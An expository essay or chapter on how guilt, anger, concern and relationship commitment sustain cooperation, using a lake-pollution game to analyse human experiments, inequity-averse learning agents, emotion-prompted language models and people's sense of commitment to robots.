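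Suppose firm B decides about its filter after seeing what A has done. If B's owner cares only about money, she will defect whatever A does. A's owner foresees this and defects too, so each firm gets 1. But if B's owner would feel too guilty to defect against a firm that had cooperated, and A's owner can tell, then A cooperates, B cooperates in return, and each gets 2. Once A has cooperated, B could get 3 by defecting, so her guilt leaves B with 1 less. But if she had been willing to defect, A would have defected too, and B would have got only 1.

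Anger supports threats in a similar way, but unlike a promise that works, a threat that works never has to be carried out. If A's owner is sure that B's owner would retaliate in a rage, A cooperates, so B's owner doesn't have to retaliate and her temper does her no harm.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, call such behaviour "rationally irrational". Unselfish acts lower a person's evolutionary fitness, but being committed to them can raise it by changing how others behave. They think researchers have concentrated too much on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that games in which players move in turn fit human behaviour better. Their theory might also explain why people cooperate more than other apes. Human hunter-gatherers are about as closely related within their groups as chimpanzees or gorillas, and don't have more repeated interactions.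 But humans make a living by planning ahead and working together, which gives them more opportunities to let a partner down halfway.

Commitment doesn't always serve the common good. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Rejecting a low offer hurts both players, but someone known to reject low offers out of anger will get better ones. The anger then changes only how the money is divided. Commitment can also reduce the total. Suppose one firm on the lake wants to go without a filter while the other runs one, and credibly threatens to do damage worth 3 if the other refuses. The threatened firm gets 0 by giving in and −2 by refusing, so it gives in, and the two firms earn a total of 3 instead of the 4 they could have earned.

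### How strong the emotion has to be

When the firms play once and choose at the same time, a firm gains 1 by defecting. A's owner will cooperate only if an emotion outweighs that gain.

| What moves A's owner | A cooperates if | In the general game |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt about defecting, as bad as losing *g* | g > 1 | g > c |
| Fear of B's anger, with probability π of damage *d* | πd > 1 | πd > c |
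| Concern for B, with weight *w* on B's payoff | w > 1/2 | w > c/b |

A 40 per cent chance of retaliation that costs A 3 is enough to deter it, because the expected loss is 1.2, but a 30 per cent chance is not, because the expected loss is only 0.9. Unlike the other two emotions, concern has a threshold that depends on how much B benefits. If a filter were worth 10 to B, a weight of just over one-tenth on B's benefit would be enough, but a fixed amount of guilt would still have to exceed 1.

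Real guilt probably varies, though, depending partly on what the other person expected. Chang and Smith, in *Social Emotions and Psychological Games*, describe models in which a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as material payoffs. In a simple version, A's guilt is proportional to how far B's payoff falls short of what B expected. If B believes that A will cooperate with probability *p*, B expects a benefit of 2*p*, and A's defection disappoints B by that amount. If A feels each unit of B's disappointment as a loss of 0.8, A cooperates when 1.6*p* exceeds 1, which means *p* must be above 0.625.

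Guilt can explain why a mere promise affects behaviour. A promise raises B's expectations, and with them the guilt that A would feel about defecting. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg developed this argument in 2006. Christoph Vanberg explored a simpler explanation in 2008, that people prefer to keep their word. If B never believed the promise, breaking it would not disappoint B, so only the second explanation predicts that A would still prefer to keep it.

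Anger also depends on expectations. Suppose A cooperated and A's owner was sure that B would too. The owner expected 2 but got 0 because B defected, a frustration of 2. Suppose also that A can give up 1 to take 3 from B, and that for each unit of frustration, the owner values a loss of 1 to B at 0.2. Revenge is then worth 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 given up, so A takes it. If the owner had thought B only 50 per cent likely to cooperate, the owner would have expected 1. Revenge would then be worth only 0.6, and A would not take it.

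*Credible Threats* (2025) builds on this connection between messages, beliefs and emotions, and finds that threats can have large effects in settings where standard analyses predict none. In the lake example, when A announces that it will punish defection, B also learns what A expects, and so has reason to think that A will be angrier if B defects. The same reasoning implies that a long history of bad treatment can weaken a threat, because people who already expect bad treatment from a partner are less disappointed when it happens.

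### Whether others can see it

An emotion helps the person who feels it strategically only if other people can detect it. In a simultaneous round of the lake game, a firm whose owner secretly feels strong guilt will cooperate and get 0 against a partner who feels none.

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested in 1993 whether strangers can tell who will cooperate. Participants talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each then chose in private whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. The payoffs, in dollars, were the same as in the lake game. After the half-hour conversations, people cooperated 74 per cent of the time. Of the people predicted to cooperate, 81 per cent cooperated. Of those predicted to defect, 57 per cent defected, more than twice the overall defection rate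 of 26 per cent.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three replications and reanalysed the data from all other replications they knew of. They confirmed that people can predict each other's choices better than chance. They consider the design a good test because the players had an incentive to deceive each other, which is missing from much of the research on how well people judge one another.

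Even when observers predict cooperation better than chance, honest players may not do better than defectors. The 1993 figures imply that observers expected cooperation from 89 per cent of those who cooperated, but also from 60 per cent of those who defected. Suppose that nearly everyone cooperates with the partners they expect to cooperate and defects against the rest. A trustworthy player then gets 1 + 2(0.89) − 0.89 = 1.89 on average. A defector gives up nothing and still receives cooperation 60 per cent of the time, for an average of about 2.2. Trustworthy players would do better only if observers misjudged fewer than 45 per cent of defectors. With the accuracy seen in the experiment, defectors would become more common until people grew warier or better at spotting them. The result could be a population with a lot of cooperation and some successful deceit.

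People also differ in how readily they cooperate. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) reports experiments in which economics students defected about 60 per cent of the time and other students about 39 per cent. The gap may partly reflect who chooses to study economics and partly what they learn from it.

Facial expressions are an obvious place to look for the signal. In one of Reed and DeScioli's earlier experiments, participants spoke freely before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers coded the muscle movements in video recordings of their faces. Players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. This was true of both "felt" smiles, which involve the muscle around the eye, and smiles without it, which are easier to produce at will. TheDeScioli result for the easier smiles is surprising if an honest signal has to be hard to fake.

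The people who received the smiles were not reliably more likely to cooperate in return. Reed and DeScioli suggest that they either doubted the smiles or believed them and saw a chance to take advantage. Taking advantage makes sense for a selfish player in the lake game, so a visible commitment to cooperate whatever happens doesn't protect the player who makes it. The commitment has to depend on what the partner does, or the partner has to feel an emotion that favors cooperation too.

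The evidence that anger makes threats credible is clearer. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports an experiment in which people played an ultimatum game online for a dollar. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a short film of the responder's face and the responder's written demand, which was for either half the money or at least 70 per cent. Proposers who saw the 70 per cent demand offered more when the face was angry than when it was neutral. The expression made no difference when the demand was for half. That demand was already believable, because people often reject less than half. So the angry face seems to have made a doubtful threat more credible, rather than simply frightening people into offering more.

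But the responder was an actress whom the researchers had trained to show anger, and the messages were written in advance. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to anger, not that anger is an honest guide to what someone will do. If anything, it shows how profitable a convincing imitation could be. (Artificial agents that show emotion to people raise this problem in a sharper form, which a later section takes up.)

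Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, reject the game-theoretic model behind Frank's theory and ask how much of the theory can survive without it. Any such model faces a difficulty. If guilt lowers a player's utility by more than 1, defecting is no longer that player's best choice, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma in utilities. Dawes's distinction between payoffs and utilities resolves this, because the lake game is still a dilemma in money. The theory must still explain how a disposition that loses money could spread, which requires the signal to be reliable enough.

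### Paying to punish a stranger

The best-known experiment on anger and cooperation is in *Altruistic punishment in humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002). Students played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 units of money each. Every unit contributed to a common project paid 0.4 to each of the four members. A contributor lost 0.6 per unit and the other three gained 1.2 between them, twice the private cost, as on the lake. Players were anonymous, and the groups changed after every round so that no two people met twice. In half of the rounds, players could see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target.

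A selfish player would never punish, because no one played with the same people again and so no one could benefit from it later. Yet 84 per cent of participants punished at least once. In most cases, people who had contributed more than average punished people who had contributed less. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it. Fehr and Gächter call the punishment "altruistic" because punishers paid for it and gained nothing material in return.

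A player who contributes nothing saves 12. If the other three spend a total of 4 on punishment, the defector loses 12, which cancels the gain from defecting. Anger therefore removes the incentive to defect only if the expected loss from punishment is at least as large as the amount saved by not contributing.

The evidence for anger itself is less direct. Fehr and Gächter described a free rider to the participants and asked how they would feel if they met that person. Nearly half rated their anger at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, and participants expected others to be at least as angry with them if they were the free rider. These answers fit the pattern of punishment well, but they concern an imagined encounter and don't show that anger caused any particular player to punish.

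Later experiments have confirmed that punishment usually raises cooperation. In 2011, Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined 187 results from experiments on incentives and found that punishments and rewards both moderately increased cooperation, with no clear difference between them. However, punishment doesn't always help the group.

Punishment does not always sustain cooperation, partly because some people punish cooperators. In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a public goods game with punishment in 16 cities around the world, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In cities such as Boston, Copenhagen and Melbourne, people mostly punished free riders. In others, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, people also spent a good deal on punishing those who had contributed more than the punisher, and the opportunity to punish did little or nothing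 for cooperation. Such punishment was more common where people disapproved less strongly of things like tax evasion and had less confidence in the rule of law. Some of it may have been revenge by people who had been punished earlier, since being punished makes people angry, as being cheated does. Anger does not reliably enforce cooperation, because it can lead people to punish cooperators as well as free riders.

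The other reason is the cost of punishment. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a full contribution of 20 makes the group better off by 12 in total. Punishing one defector enough to cancel the gain from defecting destroys 16, including the 4 that the punishers spend. The group comes out ahead only if the punishment leads to at least two extra full contributions. In 2008, Gächter and two colleagues showed that groups that could punish did worse over ten rounds than groups that couldn't, but better over fifty, because after a while the threat was enough and people rarely had to carry it out. In the same year, Anna Dreber and colleagues found that the players who earned the most in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma punished the least, and mostly responded to defectors by no longer cooperating with them.

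### Emotion or reputation

People may punish or cooperate out of concern for their reputation rather than because of an independent emotion. Fehr and Gächter's design rules out the most direct version of this explanation. Elster (2005) points out that in several such experiments, participants also know that even the experimenter can't identify their individual choices. If A punishes B and they never meet again, A cannot benefit from B's better behaviour, though whoever meets B next might. Elster's description makes clear that "altruistic" refers to this effect on third parties, which would be the same if the punisher only wanted to hurt the person who cheated.

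Reputation still matters when people are watching. Robert Kurzban and colleagues found in 2007 that participants spent more on punishing a defector when others would learn about it. But Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser found in 2005 that responders in an ultimatum game rejected low offers less often if they could send the proposer a written message with their decision, and many used the message to express displeasure. This supports the emotional explanation, because the chance to complain should not have made looking tough less valuable.

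Some researchers argue that the emotions that sustain cooperation evolved when reputation nearly always mattered. If our ancestors seldom met anyone only once, it may not have been worth telling single encounters apart from repeated ones. On this view, people in laboratories still behave as if they will meet again. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that a player who was unsure could defect in the first round and start cooperating if the game continued. They also point out that in experiments people distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely and unlikely to be repeated, which would be strange if they couldn't tell a single encounter from a series. The first objection is weaker against a partner who never forgives, because an opening defection would then forfeit all later cooperation.

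They add that the most important interactions may be repeated too rarely. Neighbours who meet daily may have only one or two chances in a lifetime to save each other from ruin or to betray each other. In the lake game's terms, δ for those occasions could be far below one half, in which case reciprocity would not keep people honest, but guilt might.

Reputation and emotion probably both motivate people to punish. Concern for reputation explains why they punish more in front of an audience, but they still punish when no one is watching because of emotion. Researchers can separate the two motives better in laboratory experiments than in everyday life, but the stakes in these experiments are small, and a person who gives up a dollar out of guilt might not give up a year's income.

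### Dislike of inequality as a reward

A designer can add a term to an artificial agent's reward that plays the functional role of an emotion. Particular events trigger the term, and it changes the agent's choices in particular ways. The agent's behaviour in a game cannot show whether it feels anything, and none of the results below depend on whether it does.

Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people in 1999. If r_i is the material reward of player *i* in a game of *N* players, that player's utility is

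U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other players. The α term lowers a player's utility when others have more, which resembles envy. The β term lowers it when the player has more than others, which resembles guilt.

In the lake game, if firm A defects while the other firm cooperates, A gets 3 and the other gets 0. The β term reduces A's payoff to 3 − 3β, so A does better by cooperating if β is above 1/3. Simple concern for the other firm requires a higher weight, 1/2. If the other firm defects, cooperating leaves A 3 behind, and A does better by defecting too. Dislike of inequality therefore turns the lake game into a Stag Hunt, as reciprocity does.

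The α term by itself makes cooperation riskier. If β = 1/2 and α = 0, A should cooperate when B is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If α is also 1/2, the required probability rises to five-sixths, because being the only cooperator now bothers A more.

Hughes and colleagues' agents played Cleanup and Harvest, the river-cleaning and apple-picking games that Christoffersen and colleagues later used to test contracts. Since the agents collect rewards at different moments, the researchers compared running totals of their rewards, giving older rewards less weight. Otherwise inequality would affect an agent every time it picked an apple just before its neighbour.

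In groups of five, agents with the guilt-like β term cooperated better in both games than ordinary reinforcement learners. In Cleanup, such groups found solutions in which two agents consistently cleared large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward was large. The β term seems to help because it penalises an agent immediately for getting ahead of the others. An ordinary agent that eats apples and never cleans gets its reward immediately, while the resulting shortage of apples comes later and is hard to connect with its cause. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

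Envy instead made agents willing to punish. Suppose A has cooperated on the lake and has a payoff of 0, while B has defected and has 3. If A gives up 1 to reduce B's payoff by 3, the gap between them shrinks from 3 to 1. That is worth 2α to A, so A punishes if α is more than one half. In the simulated games, agents with the α term punished defectors when they defected, so the defectors could learn what the punishment was for. A few envious agents could get the whole group to cooperate, whereas the guilt-like term worked only if enough agents had it. The guilt-like term was particularly effective in public goods dilemmas such as Cleanup, and the envy term in commons dilemmas such as Harvest.

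This matches the human evidence that a few people who are willing to punish can discipline others who feel no guilt. It also has a similar weakness, because an agent averse to being behind reacts to the gap regardless of how the other agent got ahead. It would react to a skilful or lucky picker as it would to a greedy one, and might react the same way to a cooperator whom others had treated well. The formula also requires agents to observe one another's rewards, which competing firms would usually prefer to hide.

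### Punishment and guilt without a built-in feeling

Artificial agents can also learn to punish when nothing in their reward resembles envy or anger. They then face the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone benefits if somebody punishes defectors, but each would rather leave the punishing to someone else. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studies learning agents that can punish their own partners (direct punishment) or agents that have interacted with somebody else (third-party punishment). In some populations the agents also have reputations and can choose their partners, so an agent could make up for the reward it lost by punishing if a good reputation brought it better partners.

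Direct punishment promoted cooperation, and worked better when combined with reputation and the choice of partners. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both led to the most cooperation in the fewest rounds of training. But populations that used direct punishment earned significantly more in total. More cooperation did not bring more welfare, because agents had to give up some of their own reward to carry out the extra punishment, as people do.

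Dasgupta and Musolesi also let agents punish cooperators, which many earlier studies did not allow. Competition for partners can encourage such punishment, because an agent may look better by making a rival look worse. A designer who copies human punishment but leaves out this possibility may overestimate how well punishment will work.

Guilt poses the opposite problem, because the guilty agent bears the loss. In a 2003 experiment by Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au, people who had been uncooperative in a repeated game became more cooperative after recalling and writing about a time they had felt guilty. In another of their experiments, participants made offers in a bargaining game and played again a week later. Among those who had first made a selfish offer, most who felt guilty about it made a generous one the second time, while few who felt no guilt did. The second experiment did not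 assign guilt at random, so other differences between people who are prone to guilt and those who are not may explain the result. Guilt mainly leads people to make up for earlier selfishness, which fits Trivers's account better than it fits a single meeting between strangers.

Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues built a similar mechanism into simulated agents in 2017. Each agent counted its own defections in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and when the count reached a threshold, it relieved its guilt by accepting a loss, as if it had apologised or punished itself. If agents did this regardless of their partners' behaviour, cooperation failed to emerge, because agents without guilt did better and took over the population. Cooperation could thrive if an agent relieved its guilt only when a partner that had defected also relieved its own. This supports the conclusion suggested by the arithmetic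 of the lake game, that guilt in people survives competition best when it responds to signs of guilt in others.

### Emotional states in language models

Because a language model has no separate guilt term that an experimenter can set, the simplest way to study emotion in one is to describe an emotional state in the prompt and see whether the model plays differently. Mikhail Mozikov and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, this way in 2024, using games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ultimatum game. GPT-3.5 responded to the emotions much as people do, particularly in bargaining. GPT-4 was more consistent and largely unaffected by the emotions, but anger could still change its choices.

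Such a result is hard to interpret. Telling a model that it is angry in effect instructs it to continue the text as an angry person would, and its training text contains many angry people who reject unfair offers. An actor could follow the same instruction without being angry. The models in that study are also several generations old, so their exact responses are a poor guide to how current models would respond.

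A more informative experiment would change the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Researchers can identify a pattern in that activity that appears when the model processes descriptions of anger or guilt, then strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model plays. If the model cooperated more on the lake when a guilt-related pattern was strengthened, and less when it was weakened, the pattern would be one cause of its choice. Its role would be closer to that of β in Hughes and colleagues' formula than to that of a word in the prompt. For the commitment theory to apply, other players would also need a way to detect this internal state before they chose. A written expression of guilt would not be enough, because a model can write the same sentence whether or not the state is present.

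## How commitment to a relationship sustains cooperation

People feel guilt and anger over particular acts, such as defecting against a partner who has cooperated. They also become attached to a partner or a group, and then make sacrifices for them without weighing each one. This can happen even between strangers whose only connection at first was a profitable deal.

### From repeated deals to attachment

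The sociologists Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon proposed an explanation in 1996 called relational cohesion theory. In their theory, two people who depend on each other, because neither can easily get as good a deal elsewhere, will reach agreements often, especially if they depend on each other equally. Each agreement makes both feel a little satisfied or excited. Since neither could have produced the result alone, they credit some of the good feeling to the relationship and come to value it as more than a series of deals. They will then stay when a good alternative comes along, give small unrequested gifts, and risk money on a new venture in which the partner could cheat them. Lawler and Yoon tested these behaviours in three experiments, and the results broadly supported the sequence.

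In 2000, Lawler, Shane Thye and Yoon extended the theory to groups of three. Their participants negotiated over a joint venture that went ahead only if all three agreed. The researchers measured commitment by the token gifts members gave one another and by how much each invested in a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma. The dilemma is the more demanding measure because a member who invested in it could lose money to the other two, whereas any member could refuse a bad deal in the joint venture.

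In the revised theory, frequent agreement builds cohesion by creating positive emotion, as before, and also by reducing uncertainty, because people who keep reaching agreements learn what to expect from each other. The results supported both explanations. But the researchers measured emotion and cohesion with questionnaires and did not assign them, so the evidence for these links is weaker than for the effects of what they controlled. People who felt friendly from the start may have agreed more often for that reason.

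People may form stronger attachments when they exchange without negotiating a deal. *Risk and trust in social exchange* compares negotiated deals with exchanges in which each person does something for the other without agreeing on what they will get in return. The exchanges without agreements produced stronger trust and emotional commitment, apparently because partners had a chance to show that they could be trusted. A binding contract like the ones Christoffersen and colleagues gave their learning agents removes that chance. If firm B must pay for defecting, firm A learns little from B's cooperation about how B would behave without the contract.

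### Staying with a partner when strangers are risky

People also stay with a partner because they distrust everyone else. Kollock (1994), in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures*, tested how uncertainty affects whom people trade with. Cheshire and Cook (2004), in *The Emergence of Trust Networks under Uncertainty*, describe the experiment's two conditions. In one, traders knew the true value of the goods on offer. In the other, they learned it only after negotiations had ended, so a seller could misrepresent it. Traders formed more lasting ties in the second condition. They kept dealing with partners who had proved honest, even though untested partners might have been more profitable. Markets for rice and rubber differ in the same way, since buyers can judge the quality of rice fairly easily but not that of rubber.

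In 1998, Toshio Yamagishi, Karen Cook and Motoki Watabe measured how much people would give up to keep an existing partner. Participants could stay with their current partner or enter a pool of strangers, where the expected return was always higher. Cheshire and Cook report that people accepted sizeable losses to avoid the risk of exploitation. They were more likely to stay if they didn't know the probability or size of a loss.

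Staying with a partner can make sense even without any attachment. Suppose firm A on the lake has a partner that always cooperates, which gives A 2 a week, and ten weeks remain. A stranger with a better filter would give A 3 a week if it cooperated, but there is a 50% chance that it never cooperates, in which case A gets 0 in the first week and then leaves.

| A's choice | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects | Average over ten weeks |
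|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the old partner | – | – | 20 |
| Try the stranger, and return if cheated | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Try the stranger, with no way back | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |

If A cannot return to its old partner, it gets 1 every week after the first. Whether A should leave therefore depends on whether the old partner would take it back.

Cheshire and Cook add that under high uncertainty, the people who trust others least are the quickest to commit. This is more consistent with wariness of strangers than with affection for a partner. *How Do Reputation Systems Affect Commitment and Social Cohesion in Economic Exchange* accordingly uses "commitment" for a stable pattern of exchange and "cohesion" for the strength of the emotional bond. Kollock's and Yamagishi's experiments are good evidence of commitment, but they don't show how much of it comes from cohesion.

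### Acting on different payoffs

Psychologists who study couples describe commitment as a change in what a person wants. In interdependence theory, developed by Harold Kelley and John Thibaut, "given" payoffs reflect a person's immediate self-interest, and "effective" payoffs are those the person acts on after considering broader concerns. The change from given to effective payoffs is called transformation of motivation. *Genuine Giving or Selfish Sacrifice* (2003) gives the example of Peter, whose friends invite him to watch football at the pub on his partner Jane's birthday. His given preference is to go, but his effective preference may be to stay with Jane because he wants her to be happy.

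The table applies this to the lake game. Each row shows how a player with a different aim would rate the four outcomes.

| Aim | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Joint payoff | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Partner's payoff | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Own payoff minus partner's | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

A player who wants the highest joint payoff or cares only about the partner's payoff cooperates whatever the partner does. The last row shows the competitive motive that Kopelman and colleagues describe.

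Transformed payoffs can come from calculation as well as attachment. *The psychology of social dilemmas*, a review by Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), distinguishes social transformations, such as concern for the partner's payoff, from temporal ones, such as concern for an action's long-term consequences. A firm that runs its filter today only so that its partner will run one tomorrow has changed its effective payoffs too. Someone who acts on transformed payoffs may therefore not be attached to anyone.

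*Willingness to Sacrifice in Close Relationships* (Van Lange, Rusbult and colleagues, 1997) defines commitment as a long-term orientation towards a relationship, including an intention to stay, psychological attachment and a sense of needing it. The paper gives four reasons why commitment might lead people to sacrifice, the first two of which are self-interested. First, committed people have more to lose if the relationship ends. Second, they expect to be together for a long time, so they gain in the long run if a sacrifice today leads their partner to make one next week, which is ordinary reciprocity. Third, they may experience a partner's good fortune as their own. Fourth, they may respond to a partner's needs unconditionally.

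In six studies, Van Lange and colleagues found that more committed people were more willing to sacrifice. People who were satisfied with the relationship, had invested a lot in it and had poor alternatives were also more willing, and commitment largely accounted for these associations. The link with poor alternatives complicates the idea of commitment as loyalty, because a person who stays for lack of anyone better might leave if someone better appeared.

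A sacrifice by one partner can also strengthen the other's commitment. *Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships* (Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues, 1999) describes a cycle in which Mary notices that John has given something up for the relationship, trusts him more, and lets herself depend on him more. She then becomes more committed and more willing to make sacrifices of her own. Two studies that followed dating and married couples respectively over time gave the model good support. The cycle depends on a conflict of interest. In the harmony game, a firm gains by installing its own filter, so its neighbour can't tell from the installation how the firm regards it.

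Wieselquist and colleagues also cite evidence that the transformation takes time. When a partner behaves badly, people with plenty of time to respond are more constructive than people who have to react at once. The difference disappears when there is no selfish impulse to overcome. Over the years, though, responding constructively can become a habit that takes little or no thought.

### Telling attachment from calculation

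The difference between calculation and attachment is clearest when both sides know which round is the last. Suppose two firms on the lake will meet for exactly ten weeks. A calculating firm defects in week ten. But suppose each owner is so attached to the other that betraying a loyal partner would feel as bad as losing 1.5. An owner who defects in week ten then gains 1 and loses 1.5, so both cooperate. Defecting in week nine would bring the same gain and loss, and would also spoil cooperation in week ten. Cooperation therefore doesn't unravel backwards from the last week.

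Cooperation in the last week would not prove attachment, because an owner might feel equally guilty about cheating a stranger. An experimenter would have to compare the last round between long-standing partners with a single round between strangers. Even then, guilt could still explain a difference, because partners who have cooperated for nine weeks expect more of each other, and guilt can grow with what the other person expects. The experimenter could reduce this problem by giving strangers an equally confident prediction that their partner will cooperate.

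Studies of couples cannot separate the effects of attachment and calculation, because a couple's relationship continues after a laboratory game ends. Comparing fixed and changing partners cannot separate them on its own either. Cook and several colleagues made this comparison in the United States and Japan, where participants decided how much to entrust to a partner and whether to return what the partner had entrusted to them. People entrusted more and cooperated more when they kept the same partner, but both attachment and calculation predict that result.

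Two other tests could separate them. One gives people a chance to help a partner who will never find out who helped, so the help cannot earn a return. The other offers people a better partner whose honesty is certain. Someone who had stayed only out of caution should leave, while an attached person might still stay. Kollock's condition with known values comes close to the second test, and people formed fewer lasting ties there, which suggests that much of the commitment in his experiment was a response to risk.

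### What loyalty costs

The most obvious drawback of commitment is missed opportunities. In the example above, a firm that could have tried the stranger and then come back, but refused, gave up 4 on average over ten weeks. Committed people may not notice such losses. Wieselquist and colleagues list several habits of thought associated with commitment, including belittling attractive alternatives and holding an excessively favourable view of one's partner.

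Commitment also makes people easier to exploit. A firm that wants the highest joint payoff keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, and gets 0 every week while the partner gets 3. Van Lange and colleagues think few people in a loving relationship would take advantage of a partner like this, and that the sacrifices would probably end if someone did. That is a reasonable answer for the reciprocal part of commitment, but it doesn't help a person who responds to a partner's needs unconditionally, which Van Lange and colleagues give as one of the reasons for sacrifice.

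Still, the same tolerance is useful when a partner has made a mistake. Committed people tend to accommodate bad behaviour instead of retaliating, so one broken filter would not start a cycle of it. But it is hard to know whether the filter really broke, and someone with a rosy view of a partner will more often conclude that it did.

Commitment can also hurt outsiders. Suppose A can fit its filter to benefit either an old partner by 2 or a newcomer by 3. If A chooses the old partner out of loyalty, the total gain is 1 lower. In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders kept their trade across the Mediterranean honest by staying within a closed network and expelling members who cheated. Closing a network protects its members, but it also keeps out honest strangers.

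### What an artificial agent could have of this

Memory is the simplest part to build. An agent can keep a record of each partner and choose those that have treated it well. This would produce stable patterns of exchange, though a record alone gives the agent no reason to refuse a better offer.

An investment that an agent cannot use elsewhere gives it a reason to stay with its partner. Suppose learning a new partner's conventions, such as who goes first when they take turns, lowers the agent's total payoff by 5. If a rival offers 0.4 more a week for ten weeks, the agent would gain 4 and lose 5 by switching, so it stays. It behaves like a committed partner, but only because switching would leave it worse off. If the rival offers 0.6 more a week, the agent would gain 6 and lose 5, so it leaves.

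A designer could also add a bonus to the agent's reward for every week it stays with the same partner. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent would turn down any offer that improved its weekly payoff by less than 0.5. But a partner that knew this could reduce the agent's weekly payoff by nearly 0.5 without the agent leaving. The bonus would therefore work best if it depended on the partner's continued good behaviour, as guilt did in the simulations by Pereira and colleagues.

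Researchers have also modelled commitment as an agreement made before a game begins. In 2013, The Anh Han and colleagues studied simulated populations in which a player could pay to propose a deal, and a partner that accepted and then defected had to pay compensation. On the lake, if arranging the deal costs 0.4 and the compensation is 1.5, a partner that accepts gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 by defecting. It therefore cooperates, and the proposer gets 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, which is better than the 1 from mutual defection. But a player that accepts such deals and never proposes one gets 2, so everyone would rather let somebody else propose. Han and colleagues found that these agreements could sustain substantial cooperation if the cost of arranging them was within certain limits, and that they worked better when both sides shared that cost.

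Such a deal is more like a contract than an attachment, because it binds a player to one action and gives neither player a reason to prefer the other as its next partner when the game ends. It also requires someone to collect the compensation.

### People who feel committed to robots

Most work on commitment between people and machines concerns the human's commitment. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, argue that a sense of commitment can make people more willing to contribute to another agent's goals and to rely on its contributions. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, write that a committed person may be patient with a robot that works badly, stay alert when it works so well that the task becomes boring, and put more effort into teaching it.

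A partner's visible effort seems to be one source of this feeling. *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity* (Chennells and Michael, 2018) reported that people put more effort into a joint task when they saw their partner making an effort. *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment* (Székely, Powell and colleagues) tested the same idea with a robot and a deliberately dull computer game. The participant steered a snake left and right towards apples, while a partner steered it up and down. The apples earned nothing and appeared more and more slowly, and the participant could end a round at any time.

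Participants believed that their partner was iCub, a humanoid robot in Genoa, and that it had to decipher a distorted string of characters to unlock each round. In fact, a program made the partner's moves, and the deciphering was an animation. Hard strings had 12 characters and took 16 to 20 seconds, while easy ones had three and took 4 to 8. The 26 people in the analysis went on playing for an average of 83.5 seconds after a hard string and 74.0 seconds after an easy one. This is a moderate effect (*d* = 0.54, or about half the typical variation in that difference between participants). The analysis left out six people who persisted so long that they didn't finish enough rounds within the hour.

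Participants also waited longer for the hard strings, and the wait alone might have made them reluctant to stop. An earlier experiment makes this less likely. Participants in that experiment played the same kind of game but were told truthfully that their partner was an algorithm, and the partner's apparent effort made no difference. People's beliefs about their partner evidently mattered, although comparing two separate experiments gives weaker evidence than a comparison within a single experiment.

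In Vignolo, Powell and colleagues' *A Humanoid Robot’s Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners’ Commitment*, a robot called iCub taught participants sequences of five movements in person. If a participant failed to copy a sequence, the robot repeated it either more slowly, which made it easier to follow, or faster, as if in a hurry to finish. The participant then taught iCub words by drawing the letters in the air, and repeated some of them when the robot appeared not to understand. Vignolo and colleagues predicted that people would slow down more for a robot that had slowed down for them. This happened only when people had met the hurried version first. The researchers conclude that people were responding to the change in the robot's behaviour. A robot's effort may therefore produce less commitment when people have never seen it act without making that effort.

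A robot would need other abilities to keep its own side of a commitment. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) proposes a framework based on monitoring and signalling, with a guide robot as its example. A robot showing a visitor the way should notice when the visitor has stopped following, for instance, and should give warning if it has to abandon the route. These abilities would make the robot a more dependable partner, but they would not stop it from leaving a visitor when another task offered a higher reward.

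The robot gave nothing up in either experiment. iCub slowed down because it was programmed to, and the snake partner made no real effort, but the people did spend extra time. A company could use the same cues to keep customers loyal to a machine that would drop them as soon as that was more profitable.

### Copies, resets and replacements

People usually know that the partner they meet next week will be the same person they met this week. But an AI agent's operator can erase its memory, run many copies of it, or replace the model while keeping its name, and each of these weakens a relationship differently.

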